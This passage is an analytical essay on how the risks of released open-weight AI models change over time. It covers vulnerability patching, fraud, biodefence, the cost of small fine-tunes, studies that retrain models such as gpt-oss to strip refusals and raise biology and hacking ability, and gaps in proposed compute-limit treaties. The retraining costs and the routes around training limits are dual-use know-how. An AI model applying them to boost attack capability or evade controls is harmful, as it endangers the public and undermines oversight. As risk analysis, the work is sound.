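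An old model's marginal risk is the harm people do with the model available minus the harm the same people would do without it. Suppose criminals who can misuse a strong closed model break into 100 companies a year, and would break into 99 if an old open model disappeared. The old model's marginal risk is then one break-in a year. If the closed model's developer shuts the criminals out, they might break into 60 companies a year using the old model, compared with 20 using no model. Total break-ins would fall from 100 to 60, but the old model's marginal risk would rise from 1 to 40.

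An old model's marginal risk may be low today only because criminals have something better. People become safer only if defences improve. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this societal adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has already spread to a given extent. Once anyone can download a model's weights, adaptation is the main option left.

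### Why defenders might stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain the first and last premises with a simple model. A developer who spends *i* dollars on training compute gets a model with performance

*p* = *f*(*i*)

Cheaper chips and better algorithms have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance. The biggest spenders therefore discover new capabilities first, and by the time an individual can afford one of them, the biggest spenders have moved further ahead. Pilz and colleagues suggest that these spenders use their lead for defence, such as by finding vulnerabilities before weaker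 models can exploit them.

A public release of weights bypasses the access effect, because everyone gets the model's performance at once without paying to train it. A lead in performance can also stop mattering when a task reaches what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling, the point where better performance no longer adds much usefulness. Handwritten digit recognition reached one in the early 2000s, when accuracy passed 99%. Near a ceiling, a rich defender can still run more copies of a model, but the outcome depends more on whether the field favours attack or defence.

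The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time lag between the best models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Besides using AI tools, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure and planning how to recover from a large attack. The buffer is short now, since AISI puts the lag for hacking at months.

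The buffer has ended for anything the open models can already do, and a freeze would lengthen it only for capabilities that no open model has yet. But a freeze would also give defenders a fixed set of models to test against. They could download the same weights attackers use, give them the best available scaffold, and run them against their own systems until the tests reveal no new vulnerabilities. This is hard to do when attackers get a better model every few months. Toner warns that new techniques might suddenly make released models much better hackers, in which case defenders would have to start testing again.

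### Software: finding flaws is easier than fixing them

The largest test so far is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to let defenders use Claude Mythos Preview before the public could. In the first month or so, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the project, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

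The Firefox comparison is useful because GLM-5.2 performs about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks. A defender with Mythos Preview can probably remove far more flaws than an attacker with GLM-5.2 would find. However, the two Firefox versions contained different code, and nobody has shown that the stronger model finds everything the weaker one would.

Other software makers report similar growth. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, compared with about 100 a month in 2025, and that Microsoft credits AI for the volume. Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly security updates, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026).

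Progress is much slower for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. The November figures below come from Anthropic's running count of the flaws its models have found (Anthropic, 2026). Coopersmith (2026) recorded the May figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
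| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of vulnerabilities patched rose from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. In May, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to write fixes. Companies that repair their own code can move faster. In three weeks, customers used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

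Some of the reports in the backlog don't describe real vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, checked 34 of the 45 reports he had received and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor ones. It also reports that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, about a third of the number on Anthropic's dashboard. An earlier check by Garrity, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a group of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

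In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, defenders have less of a lead than the second premise assumes.

Counting fixes also overstates how much safer people are. By mid-November, only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities catalogued in 2026 had reached the US government's list of those known to be exploited. Most fixes therefore close flaws that no attacker is known to have used. Some of those flaws would have become useful to attackers later, but nobody can say how many.

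#### A fix also tells attackers where to look

When a company publishes a fix, anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what was wrong. Google found a system that did this around the clock, wrote attacks, and launched them at websites that had not updated. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, some of the system's models ran on the operator's own computers.

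The fourth premise therefore matters more than the third. Fang and colleagues found in experiments that an agent does far better when it knows which flaw to attack. When defenders publish thousands of fixes, they make updated systems safer, but they also give old models hints about the flaws in systems that haven't been updated.

Many owners are slow to fix known flaws. Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, as quoted by the security company Eclypsium, found that organisations completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time for a complete fix rose from 32 to 43 days. Blizine (2026) reports that another 58% of the flaws were partly fixed and 16% were not fixed at all. According to CPO Magazine, the data end in October 2025, so they predate the surge in AI-discovered flaws.

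These numbers allow a rough calculation. Suppose owners never fix 16% of the affected systems, and half of the remaining systems get the fix every 43 days. After *t* days, the exposed share is

*E*(*t*) = 0.16 + 0.84 × 2^(−*t*/43)

That gives 58% after 43 days, about 20% after six months and 16% after one year. Halving the delay would help a lot in the first few months but would hardly change the result after a year. The calculation is optimistic, because it assumes owners will soon finish fixing partly fixed flaws, and because Verizon counted flaws within organisations, not individual machines. But it suggests that equipment nobody updates is what matters in the long run.

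Such equipment can last a long time. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) mentions connected devices that run for 20 years, and SonicWall's warning to customers to immediately replace one generation of its firewalls. If devices last 20 years and their owners replace them at an even rate, three quarters will still be in use after five years. Attackers also still target old systems. Hackaday reports that in November 2026, malicious code on the websites of 178 organisations sent visitors with older iPhones and iPads to attack kits built for Apple software from 2018 to 2023.

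Defenders have some protection that doesn't depend on updates. A second login check can make a stolen password useless, and an owner can disconnect a vulnerable machine from the internet. AI might also speed up updates. Help Net Security reports that Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install fixes written by AI agents before its engineers have finished checking them. But a bad fix can break a working system, so many organisations will still wait to install them.

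An old model's ability to break into well-maintained software will probably fall quickly, but its ability to break into neglected software will probably rise for some years, because each published fix reveals another way in.

### Biology: defences take years, but a freeze might provide them

According to The Decoder, Amodei worries that defences in biology take years. Updating a program can take minutes, but a new vaccine has to be tested in trials, manufactured and given to people. Pilz and colleagues make the related point that even a very good protein-prediction model might not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a weaker one, so having the better model may be little help.

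Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, expects closed models to get so far ahead that the danger from open models won't matter. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* quotes his view that an "army of superintelligences" in 2028 would probably discover any terrorist group that used an open model to build a bioweapon. If the weapon were released anyway, he thinks the superintelligences would know how to stop it or limit the damage.

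The post replies that this would require worldwide surveillance of people who use open models, which no single country could impose and which Amodei himself considers dangerous. It also argues that the timing is wrong, because models are already starting to help with biological weapons while the superintelligences don't exist. The timing objection seems strong, and it would be even stronger under a rule that stopped all training, since the superintelligences would then never arrive. Kokotajlo also says he isn't confident about his forecast.

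Toner replies that many biological defences don't need a better model, or knowledge of which pathogen an attacker will choose. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers and orders. Governments can stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring, and fund vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. She says she isn't a biosecurity expert and offers these only as examples.

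Amodei's argument is most worrying while open models keep improving, because defences that take five years to build can't keep up with releases every few months. After a freeze, a broad vaccine programme that started in 2027 and delivered in 2032 would face the same open models it was designed against, plus any improvements from better tools and small-scale training. The danger would stay roughly level until the vaccines arrived, and might then fall.

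Whether better defenses make an old model less dangerous depends on governments paying for them for years, even without an attack to motivate the spending. DNA screening also has gaps if some suppliers refuse to take part, because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen.

### Fraud and abusive imagery: defences don't reach the output

Better models elsewhere can't stop an old model from writing a fraudulent email, and the text may already be about as convincing as it can get. If a scam email looks exactly like a real one from a bank, a stronger detector can't improve much by analyzing the wording. It needs other evidence, such as who sent the message or where the money is going.

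In one example from Anthropic, Mythos Preview helped a bank in Project Glasswing stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The attacker's messages had apparently worked, so the case shows that such checks can still stop fraud at the payment stage. But it is a single success reported by the model's seller, and it doesn't establish how much fraud these checks prevent overall.

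Criminals can respond to a filter by sending more messages. Suppose one message in 100,000 reaches someone who falls for it, so a million messages produce ten victims. A filter that blocks 90% of messages reduces this to one victim, and sending ten million messages brings it back to ten. At 500 tokens each, ten million messages would take five billion tokens, which would cost roughly $60 to $7,000 at the low and high running costs given earlier for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Criminals are more likely to be limited by the supply of email accounts, new victims and ways to collect the money. Checks on accounts and payments therefore do more to stop them than checks on text, and work equally well when people write the messages.

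Defenders can fix even less in the case of abusive imagery, because the harm begins when somebody makes the picture on a private computer. Enforcement may deter some people from using the old model, but a better closed image generator doesn't protect anyone from it.

### What if the frontier stops moving?

The fifth premise says that closed models keep improving. A restriction regime might make that false, depending on what it forbids.

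If the rules forbid only open release, closed models keep improving while the best open model stays the same. The performance effect then benefits only people with access to closed models, and defenders' technical lead grows every year. The obsolescence argument is strongest in this scenario. But a stronger model helps only those who can use it, and Project Glasswing began with large organisations. A small hospital benefits when its software supplier fixes a product, but somebody still has to install the update. A growing lead would help most if the new models could also test fixes, rewrite old programs and manage updates for organisations that lack the staff.

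This version needs a way to decide who gets the strongest models. Lawfare warns that government licensing with unknown standards and unclear legal authority is unlikely to make anyone reliably safer. Slow or arbitrary licensing could keep a useful model from defenders while attackers kept using the open models.

If the rules stop all training of stronger models but leave existing closed models in service, their lead over open-weight models stops growing but doesn't disappear, and defenders would still have many flaws to fix. Between May and November, maintainers patched about 100 a month of the flaws Anthropic had reported in open-source software. At that rate, the existing backlog would take nearly four years to clear, though removing duplicates and mistaken reports would shorten that. Anthropic also had 37,966 candidate flaws in November, of which outside companies had reviewed only 6,376.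 For the first few years, then, the speed of patching would matter more than whether the models that find flaws kept improving.

The lack of progress would matter more later, because companies would keep writing software with new flaws and a defender's model from 2027 would keep missing the same kinds of mistake. Better scaffolds and more computation would help both attackers and defenders. Defenders would still have some advantages, because they can read private source code, search a product for flaws before releasing it, and often afford more computation.

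The obsolescence argument is weakest if a government withdraws the strong closed models from defenders too. Attackers and defenders would then use the same open models, and attackers who had stolen a closed model would have an advantage. A government that wants the open models already released to become less dangerous should therefore keep existing closed models available for defence, even if it stops developers from training better ones.

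Any version also has to last long enough for slow defences to work. The access effect makes that harder, because reproducing a given capability gets cheaper over time. Toner argues that a ban on spreading a fixed capability must become increasingly intrusive as more people become able to train such a model. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that nuclear controls were somewhat enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium.

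### When the danger falls, stays level or rises

For crimes that an attacker can repeat against many targets, a simple formula gives the break-even point:

successes per year = (budget ÷ cost per attempt) × share of targets exposed × success rate against exposed targets

If running costs fall at the best-guess rate given earlier, a fixed budget buys 1.4 times as many attempts each year as the year before. To keep the number of successes level, the exposed share must fall by about 29% a year, to less than a fifth of its starting value after five years. A single drop from 100% to 16%, as in the patching example, would offset about five and a half years of falling running costs. Better scaffolds would shorten that period, and a shortage of new targets would lengthen it.

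An old model becomes less dangerous when owners can change the systems it might target, and when those changes reach nearly all targets faster than attackers gain from cheaper computation and better tools. Well-maintained software meets these conditions best. Biology could meet them after some years if governments build broad defences and suppliers everywhere screen the orders they receive.

An old model stays about as dangerous as it was when defences don't prevent the harm it can do and improvements in the tools used with it add little. The clearest example is an image generator that can already produce abusive pictures, though the danger grows if it becomes easier to use or attracts more users. Biological advice may be another example until the defences that take longer to build are in place.

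The danger rises when published fixes reveal flaws in systems that nobody updates, when attempts get cheaper faster than payment checks improve, or when a new scaffold lets the model do something defenders hadn't tested for. It could also rise without any change in the old model, if a restriction cut defenders off from the stronger models they had been using.

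## How much could small-scale retraining add?

A freeze on further training would be hard to enforce against small-scale retraining. Governments can police the largest training runs because those runs need thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. A fine-tune may need only a few chips for an hour, and its owner can keep the resulting file private. Defenders who test their systems against the released weights may therefore miss what a retrained copy can do.

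### What a training run costs

The usual measure of training is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Passing one token through a model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training therefore costs roughly

FLOP ≈ 6 × *N* × *T*

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *T* is the number of tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a verifier scores them, and training makes the successful kind more likely. Generating the attempts takes another two operations, for a total of 8*NT*. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds two more if the trainers also run an unchanged copy of the model for comparison.

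In the table below, the compute figures for two methods that mix reinforcement learning with worked examples come from *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026). The figures for two fine-tunes are upper limits based on the chip time reported in *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b figures come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The Llama figure applies the formula to the 15 trillion tokens that Meta reports. The million-dollar run assumes that an H100 costs $4.50 an hour, the most that Wei and colleagues paid, and that the chips work at 40% of their top speed.

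| Training run | FLOP |
|---|---|
| s1 fine-tune, 1,000 examples, 32 billion parameters | at most 2.5 × 10^19 |
| Reinforcement learning with worked examples, 7 billion parameters | 7 to 9 × 10^19 |
| The s1 team's larger fine-tune, 59,000 examples | at most 1.4 × 10^21 |
| Any run that spends $1 million on H100s | about 3 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-R1, all training | about 4 × 10^24 |
| gpt-oss-120b, all training | about 5 × 10^24 |
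| Llama 3.1 405B, pretraining | about 4 × 10^25 |

A small fine-tune is thus 100,000 to a million times smaller than the training run for a large open model. The s1 run used 16 H100s for 26 minutes, which would cost about $31 at the same hourly rate.

### A thousand worked examples

Muennighoff and colleagues looked for the simplest way to make a model reason at length before it answers. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had a Google Gemini model write out its reasoning for each. They discarded badly formatted items and questions that either of two Qwen models could already answer. They chose 1,000 of the remaining questions across 50 subjects, favouring those with long reasoning.

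They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight Alibaba model, on these examples. They also controlled how long it reasoned. When the model was about to stop reasoning, the software could add the word "Wait", which often led it to check its work and correct a mistake.

| Test | Original model | After fine-tuning | With "Wait" as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 26.7% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
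| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 84.0% | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 49.0% | 56.6% | 59.6% |

Fine-tuning alone multiplied the odds of success by about 2.7 on AIME and by about 2.4 and 1.4 on the two other benchmarks. The AIME figure is the least certain because the test has only 30 problems, of which the model solved 8 before fine-tuning and 15 after. Giving the original model more inference compute didn't close the gap, even when the team sampled 64 answers and took the most common one.

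Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 chip-hours, compared with 7 for the selected 1,000, and brought no substantial gain. Training on 1,000 examples chosen at random did worse than training on the selected set, scoring 36.7% on AIME. By the team's own grading, only 53.6% of the selected examples reached the right answer, which suggests that the model mostly learned a way of working through problems from them.

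The original teacher, Gemini, was a closed model, but a freeze on closed models wouldn't stop someone from repeating the experiment. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a later version, s1.1, that replaced Gemini's reasoning with that of DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are already public.

The s1 result is a limited guide to 2027 because the Qwen model it started from had little training in long reasoning. Developers now put a lot of effort into that training before release, and an attacker can't get the same gain again from a model that already has it.

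### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model through further training. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with good training software, expert data and at least a million dollars for chip time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods to make the model as capable as they could in biology and hacking. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards without much loss of ability.

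For biology, the team trained the model on a mix of public and internal questions and taught it to search the web while it worked. Its scores rose substantially on several tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It still scored below OpenAI's closed o3 model on all but one of the internal tests, where it was one point ahead. It also remained worse than human experts at spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the team had built training data for this.

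The retrained model scored below o3 on OpenAI's internal tests, but it did about as well as o3 on average in four external tests run by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. It also scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek-R1 with web search.

For hacking, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 security puzzles. Its scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model failed every time unless it received hints. The researchers also tried having the model learn from a stronger model's solutions and having it choose among several possible next steps, but neither method added more than four points.

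They attribute the difference between biology and hacking to what the original model lacked in each. Most of the biology gain came from compliance and web search. In the hacking tests, the original model never refused, and searching helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Its failures were mostly general, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early on a promising approach. The developer had already trained the model extensively against such failures, so a little more training on security puzzles changed little.

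OpenAI had an interest in this result, which contributed to its decision to release the model, but the paper discloses several limitations of the test. The training data were small and contained no undisclosed flaws in real software, and the scaffolds were simple. OpenAI had also filtered some hazardous material out of the pretraining data, and the team didn't test the effect of restoring it. An attacker with five years could try to overcome all of these limitations, so the study is a good estimate of what a strong team could do at release, but a less reliable estimate of what retraining could eventually achieve.

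### Changing the scaffold, then the weights

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) compares retraining with scaffold work on the same model, gpt-oss-120b. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 read records of the model's attempts and rewrote its scaffold, then switched to reinforcement learning once the scores stalled. The training used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a much smaller set of added numbers. The three tasks were picking the right criminal charge from 191 in Chinese law, writing a fast program for an H100 chip, and cleaning up noisy genetic data.

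| Task | First scaffold | Best scaffold | Best scaffold and new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal charges (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Chip program (1,500 ÷ running time, higher is better) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Genetic data (quality score, higher is better) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

The most striking result is the chip program, where scaffold changes cut the running time to 12,483 microseconds and training then cut it to 1,017, slightly better than the previous record of 1,161. If the same held for attack tools, someone with a fixed, checkable problem could make much more progress by retraining than by rewriting prompts.

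Hebbar and colleagues go too far when they describe the gains as knowledge that no scaffold could supply. On the genetic data, the improvement came from two lines of code that round the results to whole, non-negative numbers, which a person could have suggested in a prompt. On the legal task, the model was rewarded for how well its classification programs did on the test cases themselves, so the 70.1% score probably overstates how well the method would do on new cases. The retrained model also had more attempts after the scaffold search stopped, and in a search for one fast program, extra attempts can find a better answer even without retraining.

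On the legal task, retraining multiplied the odds by 2.3, compared with 6.4 for the scaffold changes before it. The gain from retraining was about as large as the gain from choosing a better general scaffold. This is consistent with Wallace and colleagues' result if retraining helps mainly on narrow tasks that the developer never trained for. An attacker would need a verifier and a supply of safe practice attempts, as in the self-training that Wei and colleagues tried on their hacking agent.

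For a model that has already had extensive agent training, a reasonable estimate is that small-scale retraining multiplies the odds of success by 1 to 1.5 on general work and by 2 to 3 on a narrow task with a good verifier. Only a handful of experiments support these ranges, and none involved real attacks.

### Should a release be judged by its pretraining?

Some people think that tests at release measure the wrong thing, even when they include fine-tuning. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, gives it most of its knowledge and skill, and later methods build on that. Since nobody can recall released weights, people could also use methods invented years later to get more out of them. On this view, governments should judge a release by how much computation went into pretraining and how well the model predicts text.

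The standard example is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, before OpenAI had shown its first reasoning model. Six months later, the s1 paper provided a public method for turning an ordinary model into one that reasons at length. If the compute needed grows in proportion to model size, applying the method to Llama would take about 90 chip-hours, or $400. Without DeepSeek-R1, released at about the same time, a retrained Llama might have become the best open reasoning model, with an ability that no test in July 2024 would have found. This example is a projection from smaller Qwen models, but the cost is so low that even a large error wouldn't matter.

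Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the ability to reason was already present after pretraining and that their examples "just" activated it. This explanation supports the argument, and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) interprets the result the same way.

If fine-tuning only brings out abilities a model already has, then pretraining limits what later training can add. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested this by comparing pass@*k*, the share of problems solved at least once in *k* attempts, before and after reinforcement learning. On mathematics problems, the trained models did better than the originals when given only a few attempts, but the originals caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. Training had apparently made correct answers more frequent without adding problems the model could solve.

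A plausible reason for this is that reinforcement learning rewards successes, and a problem the model never solves provides none to reward. But the test isn't conclusive, because a model that makes hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right number through bad reasoning, and pass@*k* counts that as a success. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) accepts the basic pattern but argues that training does encourage correct reasoning.

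*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can create new abilities by improving simple skills until the model can combine them. Suppose a task has five steps and the model succeeds at each 20% of the time. It completes the whole task about once in 3,000 attempts. If training on the separate steps raises each to 80%, it completes the task about one time in three. For an attacker, this is a new ability, even though one could call it bringing out existing skill because the model could already do every step.

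The disagreement therefore matters less for security than for the theory of learning. More frequent success is most of what an attacker needs against a live target, though it matters little to one who can practise offline.

The argument about pretraining is correct that release-day tests can miss a lot, but pretraining compute is a poor measure of how much they miss. Alibaba reports pretraining Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, which would put the 32-billion-parameter model at about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the figure for gpt-oss-120b. Fine-tuning greatly raised the Qwen model's mathematics scores but barely raised the gpt-oss hacking scores. The comparison is loose because the subjects differ, but the remaining gain seems to depend heavily on how much capability the developer has already drawn out of the model. A sensible assessment would test a model after the best fine-tuning known at the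 time, then add a margin for methods not yet discovered.

### Which training limits would catch this?

The most detailed proposal comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to superintelligence development. Their draft agreement counts any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, and limits it more strictly than the training of new models. It also lets people keep up to 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside monitored facilities. The last column shows how long a cluster of 16 H100s would need at 40% of its top speed.

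| Rule in the MIRI draft | Training compute | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| No approval or monitoring | below 10^22 FLOP | up to 18 days |
| Approval and monitoring | above 10^22 FLOP | more than 18 days |
| Ban on training existing models further | above 10^23 FLOP | more than 6 months |
| Ban on all training | above 10^24 FLOP | more than 5 years |

The s1 run could have been 400 times larger without needing approval. A run that spent $1 million on H100s would exceed the 10^23 FLOP limit, so the agreement would forbid an attacker from using the whole budget that Wallace and colleagues imagined. But it would still allow a lot of reinforcement learning. GLM-5 uses about 42 billion parameters per token, so a run could process 30 billion tokens before it reached 10^22 FLOP. That is enough for 30,000 practice attempts of a million tokens each, ignoring the extra arithmetic that long inputs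 need.

Memory may limit retraining before the compute cap does. Sixteen H100s hold 1,280 gigabytes, enough to store GLM-5 at 8 bits per parameter but not to retrain all of its weights by the usual methods. Those methods store several extra numbers for each weight, and low-rank adaptation avoids most of that extra memory use. Someone willing to wait six months could also break the rules on private machines. The draft's definition of a training run leaves unclear whether several small runs on the same model count as one.

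Other proposed limits would cover even less. *Taking control* (2023) recommends a ban above 10^24 FLOP, partly because most AI development needs far less. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) mentions another proposal at 10^24 and one from the campaign group PauseAI at 10^25. It also describes disagreement about whether such limits should count post-training at all. If they count only pretraining, someone could run reinforcement learning on already released weights at any scale. If they count all the training a model has ever had, even a one-minute fine-tune of gpt-oss-120b would exceed a 10^24 limit.

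To catch runs like s1 directly, a government would have to set a limit of about 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 reaches in seven hours. It would then have to watch individual chips, including those in ordinary offices and universities. Scher and colleagues deliberately leave small runs alone because they want to prevent superintelligence, not every misuse of existing models. They say that if an existing model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would be more invasive.

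Their draft restricts research partly because they worry that a new method could make fine-tuning far more effective. Its definition of frontier methods covers post-training but excludes prompting and anything else that leaves the parameters unchanged. The restrictions might slow the discovery of better fine-tuning methods, but s1's code and data are already public, and most scaffold work would stay legal.

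## What would the stock contain if a restriction began in 2027, 2028 or 2030?

Retraining, better scaffolds and cheaper computing all build on whatever weights are public when a restriction begins. Developers are still adding to that stock, and in the first week of November 2026 they released or announced at least three large open-weight models. The models available to attackers would therefore depend largely on when the restriction began.

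### The strongest open models in late 2026

Most of the leading open models are Chinese. In early November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the French company Mistral published those of Large 4, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Version 5 of the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. K3.1 Pro scored 46 points, the most of any open model, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with 32 each.

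Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the best closed model at the time, scored 58. Within weeks, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

V4.1 Flash is the more practical model for someone with little money. DeepSeek (2026) reports that it has 552 billion parameters but uses only 8 billion for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. The company says that V4.1 Flash outperforms the larger V4-Pro, which DeepSeek is phasing out of its own service, and that a V4.1-Pro will follow. The October revision of V4.1 Flash costs $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens at off-peak times, and among large open models only Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6-Pro costs less per task, according to Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*. The main weakness of V4.1 Flash is that it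 tends to make up an answer when it doesn't know one.

Tencent (2026) announced another large model, Hy4, on 4 November and promised to release the weights within days.

The best public evidence on hacking concerns Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. AISI and CAISI's joint tests in July 2026 included ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of Chrome flaws. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, but the benchmark also gives points for partial progress towards a working attack. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, Kimi K3 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

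The agencies switched off the American models' safeguards for this test, so an ordinary customer couldn't get the same results from them. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the agencies gave K3 only some of their usual tests because of how they hosted it, and their overall estimate of its hacking ability is less certain because it relied on ExploitBench alone.

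K3 did better on AISI's simulated company network, completing the attack in one run out of ten, though the strongest closed models complete it in six or seven. The agencies concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Moonshot also published some of the software it uses to run K3 and to operate agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, so the stock includes that software as well as the model.

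### How far behind are open models?

Testers estimate the open-weight lag by counting the months between the release of a closed model and the release of an open model that matches its performance. Epoch AI puts the lag at about 4 months for general capability. Mozilla gets 4.4 months from a fit to METR's time horizons, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. AISI estimates 4 to 7 months for hacking alone. It had measured 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

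Part of the difference arises because the groups measure different skills. Even within hacking, GLM-5.2 was 4 months behind on short tasks and nearly 7 on the simulated network. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, may explain why the lag is longer in hacking. Michael Kratsios, the American government's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder points out that Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on such outputs would learn a lot about coding but little about attacks. This is speculative, but if it's correct, the lag in hacking could grow as closed developers improve their filters.

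The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. The best open model was 3 points behind the best closed one on the previous version of the Artificial Analysis index, and 12 points behind on version 5. The October revision of V4.1 Flash fell from 45 points to 32, while Opus 5.5 scored 58 on both versions. Private questions or answers now make up 60% of the index, which makes it harder for developers to train for. But the new version also has different science and coding tasks, so the drop doesn't show that open developers had been training for the old one.

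*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against using one set of benchmarks for all models, because each benchmark suits models from a particular period. An old test can hide a gap between good models because they all score near the maximum. Zvi thinks K3 does better on benchmarks than in practice (*On Kimi K3*). He puts it at least 4 months behind the closed frontier, and his best guess is 6.

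Some short estimates of the lag compare an open model with a closed one that wasn't the best available. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro took only 93 days to match one American model but was still 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Intelligence Index.

The lag is also longer for someone who wants to run a model privately. Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months applies when both models run on hosted services. K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and a common serving program needs at least eight of NVIDIA's GB300 chips to run them. By Mozilla's figures, the best open model that fits on one server was 10 points behind the top of the index, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 points behind.

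Nobody can measure how far open models lag behind a closed model until one of them has matched it. Two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will make similar jumps. If the lag is 4 to 7 months, an open model would match those two between August and November 2026. Kimi K3 fell well short of the leading American models in July. K3.1 Pro is the next open model that might catch up, but the only hacking scores for it come from Moonshot itself.

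### Why 2027, 2028 or 2030?

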